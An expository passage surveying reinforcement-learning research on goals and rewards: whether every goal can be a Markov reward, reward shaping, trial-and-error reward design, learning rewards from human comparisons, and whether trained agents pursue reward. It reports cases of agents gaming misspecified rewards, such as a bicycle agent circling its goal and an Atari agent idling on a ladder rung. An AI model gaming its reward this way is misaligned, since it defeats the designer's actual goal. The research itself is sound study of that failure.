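Planning can also develop without a separate planner. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes an agent made of standard neural-network parts that learned by an entirely model-free method. It outperformed the best existing methods in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. It also did better with extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would. Whatever it knew about the game helped it look ahead, but it had learned this for one type of objective.

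Newer systems further blur the distinction between policies and world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats a policy as a predictor too, with the next action predicted from the situation and the task. One network can learn to be both a policy and a world model, so a designer can keep the task as a separate input without building separate parts for knowledge and decisions.

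### The cost of keeping knowledge and objective apart

Separation takes extra computation as well as extra data. On the grid, an agent with a Q table for the current target compares five numbers to choose an action. An agent that stores only the 45 transitions must first compute the values. Starting from zero, value iteration takes 66 passes to bring every value within 0.01 of its true value. Each pass looks up all 45 transitions, for a total of nearly 3,000 look-ups.

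The agent can store the result to avoid repeating this work, but the result is a Q table for one reward. If the reward never changes, the agent will never need the transitions again, and a designer short of memory has good reason to delete them. An efficient agent with a single lasting objective will therefore tend to mix its knowledge with its objective, even if it started with the two cleanly separated.

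This argument is about resources, so its strength depends on how often the objective changes. An agent whose target moves every few steps should keep the transitions. Goal-conditioned values are a compromise. They take 405 entries on the grid instead of 45, but the agent needs no planning when the target moves to another cell. They suit a designer who knows what kinds of goals to expect, while the transitions are more useful to an agent that might receive any reward.

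## Can every goal be written as a reward?

All the agents described so far receive their objective as a reward function, or as a target state that stands for one. This works only if the person with the goal can write it in that form. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured in 2004 that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*).

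Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, make a related proposal in *Reward is enough* (2021). They suggest that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. An agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Their proposal could be true even if some goals had no reward function, because it concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a given reward. But they also write that a single reward can represent different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied by arguing for rewards with several components.

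### Two rooms and two lamps

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* defines a goal in several ways, including as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses that set if every acceptable policy is optimal under it and every other policy is worse. Some sets have no such reward function, and a version of the paper's two-state example shows why.

A robot alternates between a left room and a right room, spending one step in each, whatever it does. In each room it switches on a red lamp or a blue one. Its designer wants different colours in the two rooms but doesn't mind which room gets which. A policy is a choice of one colour for each room, so two of the four policies are acceptable.

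With a discount of 0.9 and a start in the left room, the robot spends 5.26 discounted steps in the left room and 4.74 in the right, under every policy. If L and R are the rewards for each colour in the left and right rooms, then

$$V(\text{red, blue}) = 5.26\,L(\text{red}) + 4.74\,R(\text{blue})$$

and likewise for the other three. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the values of the two unacceptable ones:

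$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue})$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. If the designer makes the two acceptable policies optimal, the other two must be optimal too.

The task "always move in the same direction" can't be written as a reward on a grid for a similar reason. If a reward makes always moving up, down, left or right equally optimal from any starting cell, then all four moves are optimal in every cell. An agent that goes right in one cell and up in the next is therefore also optimal, even though it changes direction.

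The same paper gives an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can solve a list of these. The method was tested on random sets of policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task can also have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both, so the designer may need to know where the agent will act.

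### How much does the failure matter?

The lamp designer could pick one acceptable policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function. For instance, the designer could give a reward of 1 for red in the left room, 1 for blue in the right room and 0 otherwise.

Skalse and Abate nevertheless prefer a stricter test, because trained agents rarely find the best policy in a complex world. In this test, the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. The lamp reward fails because red in both rooms is unacceptable but earns 5.26, while blue on the left and red on the right is acceptable but earns 0. If the blue lamp in the right room broke, red in both rooms would earn the most reward.

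Enlarging the state solves the problem. Suppose the state also records the colour of the last lamp, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it picks the other colour. Both acceptable policies then receive a total of 9, since the first step gives no reward, and both unacceptable ones receive 0. The increase in size is modest here, from two states to five. But the controlled Markov process now includes a record that only this goal needs, which is a problem for a designer who wanted to keep the process free of any objective.

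### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They give five conditions that a goal must meet, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

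Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this is always reasonable. Someone may find a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to compare, which isn't the same as finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a free coffee to the breakfast would make the person prefer it. A reward function can't express a goal that leaves such pairs unranked.

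Transitivity rules out cycles in preferences. A robot that must do whatever most of its three users prefer can violate it. If the users rank three errands ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. Suppose a designer scores a plan by its average return minus the variance. A guaranteed return of 3 scores 3, and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0. If each is mixed evenly with a guaranteed 0, the first becomes an even chance of 3 or 0, and the second stays the same. Independence requires the first to still be better, but it now has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75, which is below 0.

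Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For a goal that puts safety before everything else, no such gamble exists in some cases. If A is a delivery without a collision, B is staying at home and C is a collision, then any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic theory for goals with strict priorities of this kind.

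These four conditions guarantee that each history can be given a utility u such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before the step, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

The fifth condition, temporal indifference, removes this dependence. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

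$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

where t · A is the step followed by A, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. The extra step may shrink the difference between the futures by a fixed factor but can't reverse it. The lamp goal violates this condition. After red in the left room, blue is the better choice for the right room, and after blue it is the worse one.

To get the reward, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t by itself. The equation becomes u(t · A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the immediate reward plus the discounted utility of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward of this form if and only if it meets all five conditions, and they provide a computer-checked proof.

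Their discount can differ from step to step, and it is part of the goal because it comes from the preference. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth condition to a fixed discount. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) requires only that adding the same first step to two futures never changes which is better. This condition also gives each step a reward and a multiplier, but the multiplier may be larger than 1.

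The theorem settles the hypothesis only for people who accept this definition of a goal. The definition excludes, for example, a wish about what the robot would do in a room it never enters, because two policies that produce the same histories count as equally good. Bowling and colleagues reply to the objection that real people violate the conditions. They distinguish a person's goals from how the person pursues them, so irrational choices don't prove that the goals are irrational.

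### Risk

Some cautious goals can be written as a reward once the state includes what the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The square root of the total expresses this preference, giving 2.24 for the certain 5 and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But if the agent has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. Earlier earnings have reversed the choice, which violates temporal indifference. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward on the original state can reproduce a curved utility of this kind.

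If the state includes the running total, the reward for each step can be the increase in that total's square root. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that rewards can represent risk aversion, provided the state contains enough of the past. The variance penalty is harder to represent because it violates independence, however much of the past the state contains. Abel and colleagues write that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, which is true of the variance penalty but not of the square root.

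### Several objectives and limits

Skalse and Abate also prove that when a goal combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, maximising the worst of several returns, counting how many returns pass a threshold, and maximising one return while keeping another above a limit.

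A delivery robot shows what goes wrong with a limit. It has three plans for each day:

| Plan | Deliveries | Scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Careful | 4 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The owner wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most one scratch a day. The owner prefers the careful plan to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. Suppose the robot now tosses a coin each morning and stays at home on heads. The careful plan then averages 2 deliveries and half a scratch a day, while the fast plan averages 5 deliveries and one scratch. Both are now within the limit, so the owner prefers the fast plan. Mixing each plan with the same third option, staying at home, has reversed the owner's preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

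The robot does best by tossing the coin and going fast on tails. The designer might try a reward of 1 per delivery and −5 per scratch, which gives both the fast plan and staying at home a score of 0. The coin toss is then optimal, but so is going fast every day. An engineer can adjust the penalty during training until the robot stays within the limit, but the reward alone doesn't enforce that limit.

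One alternative is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses the same two-state problem as the lamp example. The designer could define one return for red and another for blue, and require each to be at least 4. Each acceptable policy scores 5.26 on one return and 4.74 on the other, while each unacceptable policy scores 10 on one and 0 on the other. This solves the problem without a larger state, but an agent that only maximises one number can't use the requirement directly.

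### Goals about sequences and possibilities

Many ordinary instructions concern the order of events. Suppose an agent on the nine-cell grid must repeatedly collect a parcel from the top-left corner and take it to the bottom-right. If the state includes only the agent's cell, the reward in the bottom-right corner can't depend on whether the agent has the parcel.

A reward machine adds the missing memory. It is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress and determines which rewards apply. Here it needs two internal states, "no parcel" and "parcel", and it gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the bottom-right corner with the parcel. The agent can be in any of the nine cells with either internal state, so the combined problem has 18 states and ordinary methods can solve it.

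Linear temporal logic expresses such goals as formulas, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, reward machines can express the same patterns as regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search text. Unlike temporal logic, reward machines can't express requirements on infinite sequences.

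"Keep returning to the top-left corner forever" is a requirement of this kind. With a reward of 1 for each step in the corner and a discount of 0.9, an agent that stays there for ten steps and then leaves for good earns 6.5. An agent that returns every tenth step forever earns 1.5, though only it meets the requirement. The best policy, staying in the corner forever, also meets the requirement, so the reward is wrong only in how it ranks the other policies. Average reward per step ranks the first two agents correctly, at 0 and 0.1. But it also gives 0 to an agent that keeps returning forever at longer and longer intervals, which meets the requirement too.

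*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes all these notations in its comparison. When the goal is a temporal-logic formula, it ranks policies by how likely they are to satisfy the formula, which avoids the problem with the corner. But the formula doesn't distinguish between an agent that returns every tenth step and one that stays away for a million steps at a time.

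Skalse and Abate identify another class, which they call modal tasks. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. A designer who knew the layout could penalize every cell with no way back, but those penalties would be wrong once someone locked a door on the only route back. The goal depends on the environment's transitions, so a reward function written without knowledge of them can't capture it.

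### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, organise these results using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They treat a reward function as syntax and the preference over behaviour that it produces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same preference, just as an active sentence and its passive version can describe the same event.

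On this view, the lamp example gives a perfectly clear goal that the language of Markov rewards cannot express. Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem to say that every finite environment contains such a goal, but the original proves only that some do. An environment with a single state is a counterexample to the stronger version, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action can express any set of acceptable policies there.

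Abel and Ho also consider how goals combine. In their example, a rat can have the goal of reaching a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the large piece and a small pink one. The best route for each goal includes a detour to the small piece. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large piece, so that it misses both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

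Adding the optimal values of two rewards doesn't always give the optimal value of their sum, either. In the three-cell row, the optimal value of the middle cell is 9 if one end gives a reward of 1, and still 9 if both ends do. Successor features and forward-backward representations avoid this problem by combining the rewards before choosing a policy.

Languages for goals also differ in how easy they are to use. Markov rewards suit the Bellman equation, which is a large part of their appeal. The alternatives that Abel and Ho list include reward-producing programs, which Guy Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2025. For example, a program could award one point for each ball that lands in a bin, or two if the ball bounced off a wall first. Such programs can express more than Markov rewards can, but they may be harder to use in planning.

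Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals will reduce to some kind of preference, although their earlier paper with Harutyunyan described preferences as just one more language for goals. Which goals a preference can express depends on what it compares. A preference over policies in a known environment can express the wish to be able to return, but Bowling and colleagues' preferences over histories can't, because they don't refer to the environment.

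### Proposals to drop or supplement reward

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to eliminate the reward function. They argue that rewards are hard to specify in complicated worlds, and that value functions hide which events an agent expects to cause. Their agent instead receives the probability g(s, a) that an action achieves the goal and the probability c(s, a) that it breaks no constraint. It then maximises the chance of success:

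$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \Big[\, g\,c + (1-g)\,c \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\kappa(s') \Big]$$

The first term is the chance of succeeding now without breaking a constraint. The second is the chance that the task is still open, multiplied by the chance of success from the next state. Among the actions with the highest chance of success, the agent picks the fastest. It also records where and when each policy is likely to end, so it can join policies into longer plans.

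On the grid with the dangerous centre, the designer sets c to 0 in the centre cell. Walking through that cell then has no chance of success, while going around it succeeds with probability 1, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty. But the agent would accept any delay for the slightest improvement in its chances, so a user willing to take some risk to save time would have to add a trade-off between the two.

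The equation also has the form that Bowling and colleagues derived, with gc as the reward and (1 − g)c as a discount that varies from step to step, so maximising the chance of success is a case of maximising reward. The approach differs from standard reinforcement learning in giving success strict priority over speed and in the information the agent stores about each policy.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things have goals that violate the conditions. They concede that having many drives doesn't prove this, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. Instead, they argue that a need such as staying within a safe temperature range is a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. They treat such needs like the delivery robot's limit on scratches, which violates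 independence.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the robot's limit applies to an average, while an animal dies if its actual temperature goes too high, whatever the average. The probability of staying alive is an ordinary expected value, and a reward can express it if the state includes the temperature. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers. But the lack of an overall ranking of organisms doesn't show that any individual organism has a goal with unranked outcomes.

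Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether describing the world can be separated from evaluating it. They define a goal as a preference over probability distributions of experiences, and group the distributions that are equally good for that goal. If someone only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one group. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group. Goals and states therefore arise together, as in the lamp example, where the goal required a larger state.

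An agent that stored only these groups would have the same trouble with a new goal as one that stored only a Q table. For example, someone who had grouped all the routes together would not know which of them passed the café. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which does not depend on the goal, and that it uses this model to form the groups for a given goal. They leave open how the agent learns the model.

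## Must the reward used for training be the goal the designer has in mind?

If a designer can write a goal as a reward function, many other reward functions will lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward on the nine-cell grid, or adding 1 to each, does not change the best policy, and neither do some much larger changes. This freedom is useful because some rewards are far easier to learn from than others. It also means that nobody can infer the goal directly from the reward function or the values.

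### Rewards for progress

Agents often learn slowly if they earn no reward until they reach a target. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but careless shaping can keep the agent from reaching the target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that earned reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles around the destination, earning reward on each approach without ever arriving.

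The same thing can happen on the grid if the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every step that takes the agent one column to the right. From the middle column, moving right and staying there earns 2 + 9 = 11, but going back and forth between the middle and right columns earns 15.3, so the agent never settles in the target column.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to add such rewards. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

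$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays for going back. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change how policies rank against each other. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are.

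Let the potentials of the three columns be 0, 1 and 2. A step right from the left column now earns 0.9, and a step right from the middle column earns 0.8. Staying in the middle column costs 0.1. The action values become:

| Action | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 8.1 | 8 | 8 |
| stay, up or down | 7.29 | 7.1 | 8 |
| left | 7.29 | 6.29 | 7.1 |

Each entry has fallen by the potential of its column. The state values have changed from 8.1, 9 and 10 to 8.1, 8 and 8, but the best actions are the same. Someone who assumed the agent's goal was the state with the highest value would now pick the left column, which the agent leaves at once.

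Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that doesn't come from a potential, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make some other changes. On the grid, for example, the bonus for moving right does no harm if it is below 1.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without changing the reward. A learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards, so a potential works like a first guess at the values.

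The best guess is the optimal value function. With potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10, the best action in every cell earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would act optimally. The designer has put the results of planning and knowledge of the grid's layout into the reward.

### When a different reward works better

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but many agents never find it. The designer of a limited agent may do better with a reward that doesn't match the goal at all.

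Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise by separating the reward from a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life. They define the optimal reward for a given agent as the one that gives the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. In animals, evolution takes the place of the designer.

They tested the idea on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent that eats stops being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that ran for 75,000 steps.

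Many of these rewards led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. All the rewards that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, but if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, agents drank so much that they ate too little. The penalty gives the agent some transition knowledge in advance, namely that thirst will get in the way of eating.

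In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best reward still encouraged opening boxes. Agents trained on it practised opening them during the empty period and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how.

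Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a reward different from the designer's objective can help because the agent is limited. Their agents hunted for worms on a small grid with three corridors, and the designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. Agents that could plan only a few steps ahead searched better with a bonus for actions they hadn't tried recently. The bonus sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. It didn't help agents that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm, or agents that couldn't plan at all, which acted at random whatever the reward.

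Three more experiments gave agents a misleading picture of the world. In one, the agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it. In another, it couldn't tell two cells of a dark room apart. In the third, its model left out the link between a fan's wind and the worm's position. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
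| Designer's objective as reward | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Benchmark | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In the hidden-worm world, the benchmark is an agent that remembers where it has looked. In the other two worlds, it is the best agent that takes the long way round the trouble spot. In the hidden-worm world, an agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on worms.

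In the dark room and wind worlds, the best rewards penalised the agent for entering places its model predicted badly. The reward tuned for one of these worlds also worked well in the other. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from a reward that differs from the designer's objective, so the case for a different reward should weaken as agents improve.

All these searches used the designer's objective to score the candidate rewards, so the designer must be able to measure that objective even if the agent never receives it. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis later developed a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime.

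### Rewards tuned by trial and error

People usually do this search by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. If the best reward depends on the learner's limits, a reward tuned for one learner may fail with another.

Booth and colleagues tested this in the world with food and water, using episodes of 200 steps. Each reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They chose each number from nine values, discarded the combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked them again.

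The two rankings had little in common. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.11 for two different learning rates and between 0.04 and 0.12 for different discount factors. The discount results are weaker evidence, because changing the discount factor can change which policy a reward favours. Changing the learning rate can't do that, so the low correlation between learning rates must come from how the agents learned.

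Switching algorithms had a similar effect. With one reward, agents trained using DDQN spent about 139,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training, but those trained using A2C spent only about 15,000. This makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable if the researchers tuned the reward for one of them.

The researchers also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants chose something more elaborate. Of the 30 rewards, 25 made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners.

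One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. They gave the best state a reward of 1, the worst −1, and being hungry but not thirsty 0.3. The best policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. Most participants (83%) also set rewards by rating how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

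Many participants also tuned their rewards too closely to one learner. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study covers only one small world, but experts would probably make at least as many mistakes in a complicated one. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps the learner.

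Language models can now search for reward functions. In Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes reward functions as code, agents train on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. This is still trial and error with a particular learner, so it could produce rewards that suit only that learner. Someone also has to supply the score used to compare rewards.

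### What behaviour leaves open

Another approach is to infer the reward from what people do or prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what various kinds of data can reveal about the reward, even in unlimited amounts.

Perfect behaviour reveals little about an expert's reward. An expert who wants to be in the right-hand column of the grid always moves right. An expert who also gets a reward of 0.5 for each step in the middle column does exactly the same, so an observer cannot tell the two apart, however many demonstrations they see.

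Mistakes are more informative. In a common model, people choose each action with probability proportional to e^{βA}, so they choose worse actions less often. The action's advantage, A, is its value minus the value of the best action, and β sets how reliable the person is. With β = 1, the first expert moves right from the middle column 42% of the time and the second 31% of the time, because wasting a step there loses the second expert less value.

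Even this kind of data can't reveal a potential. Shaping lowers all the values in a state by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. An expert with the potentials 0, 1 and 2 would also move right 42% of the time.

People can instead compare short clips of behaviour. If they choose the clip with the higher return more often, by an amount determined by the difference in return, then unlimited comparisons are enough to work out the reward for every possible transition. If they always choose the clip with the higher return, the comparisons give only the order of the clips. That may not be enough in a world with randomness, because the order doesn't show whether a gamble between the best clip and the worst is better than a clip in between.

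Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the same environment, because the rewards that fit the data often all lead to the same best policy. It can matter a great deal in a different environment. On the grid, moving up from the centre always leads to the top-middle cell. If rewards can depend on the next cell, demonstrations give no information about the reward for moving up and landing somewhere else. If wind then starts to blow the agent sideways, the inferred reward for those landings could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects any data computable from the Q-values, though it disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action. Data from several environments can also reduce it.

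### Means mistaken for ends

Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about how people choose. Marklund and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

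When people compare clips, they consider what is likely to happen next as well as the rewards inside each clip, but the usual method of learning from comparisons assumes they judge only by those rewards. A chess player may prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, although the player's only goal is to win. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method can learn the value function instead of the reward if the clips show single steps from a shared starting state and people judge them by the value of the state that follows. With the discounted values of the grid, the learned rewards would be 8.1, 9 and 10, up to an added constant, instead of 0, 0 and 1.

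An agent on the grid would still go to the right-hand column. In other worlds, however, the mistake can be disastrous. The 2026 paper describes a world with three states, which the following numbers illustrate:

- In the common state, the agent earns 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time and takes it to the intermediate state.
- In the intermediate state, it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or go on to the target.
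- In the target, it earns 20 and then returns to the common state.

A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, because people approve of an agent that has reached that state. Under this reward, the full cycle earns 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

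Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small, fixed share of the value function into the reward has this effect if the target's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The danger arises when the agent can't return often to the states people want for their own sake, but can easily remain in a state that is useful only for reaching them.

They see the same pattern in an Atari experiment from 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

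The value function is safe to use as a potential, which adds reward when the agent reaches a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. It is dangerous to use as a reward because the agent then receives more reward for every step it stays in that state.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to keep the two apart. They assume that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus an estimate of what will follow:

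$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits both r and V to people's choices, then discards V. V reflects what people believe and doesn't have to be correct.

Suppose a robot in a corridor should reach a treasure to the right as quickly as possible, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking one step left to a dead end, and another shows it taking two steps right. The first clip has the higher total reward, −1 against −2. Most people would choose the second, but someone who wrongly believed that the left end of the corridor connects to the right end might choose the first. The bootstrapped model can explain that choice by a high estimate of the left end's value, without placing any reward there.

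Another existing model assumes that people add up the advantages of the actions in a clip. A learner using this model, given the true layout, would infer that the person wanted the robot to go left. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data and the true transition probabilities would recover a suitable reward under each model.

| What people base their choices on | Learner assumes rewards only | Learner assumes advantages | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
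|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | yes | no | yes |
| Advantages, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Advantages, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. With about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same cell made learning faster, because the estimates of what would follow cancelled out.

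That is a lot of comparisons for 25 cells, and the simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, which real people may not do. If real people judge actions by mistaken estimates of advantage, none of the three models can separate what those people want from what they believe.

### A reward supplied at the time of use

An ordinary reward function both defines the task and guides the learner. A forward-backward agent finishes training before anyone supplies a reward, so the user doesn't need to add bonuses for progress or exploration. A user who finds a mistake in the reward can correct it and compute a new policy without retraining the agent.

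The agent may act on only an approximation of that reward, so a user might still get better results from a reward that differs from the goal, as with the worm-hunting agents. But testing each candidate reward no longer requires a training run.

The reward must still be correct in situations the designer didn't think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot called Rob, whose designer, Alice, specifies its reward through predictions about the terrain. Rob encounters lava, which Alice hadn't considered. The predictions become meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and Rob may drive into the lava. Being able to revise the reward quickly would help Alice only if she noticed the problem in time.

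One response is to treat the reward that Alice writes as evidence about her goal, not as a complete statement of it. Booth and colleagues argue that their study supports this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when the two were further apart.

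## Does a trained agent end up pursuing its reward?

A reward affects an agent only through training, even if it matches the designer's goal exactly. After training, many agents never receive another reward, and their behavior depends on the habits, values or plans they have learned. An agent trained with a reward may or may not seek it.

### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that researchers too often assume it will. The essay is about model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, such as REINFORCE. After an action a in state s, REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

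$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return G that followed the action affects how far the parameters move. The policy takes only the state as input, so it can earn a high return without representing reward.

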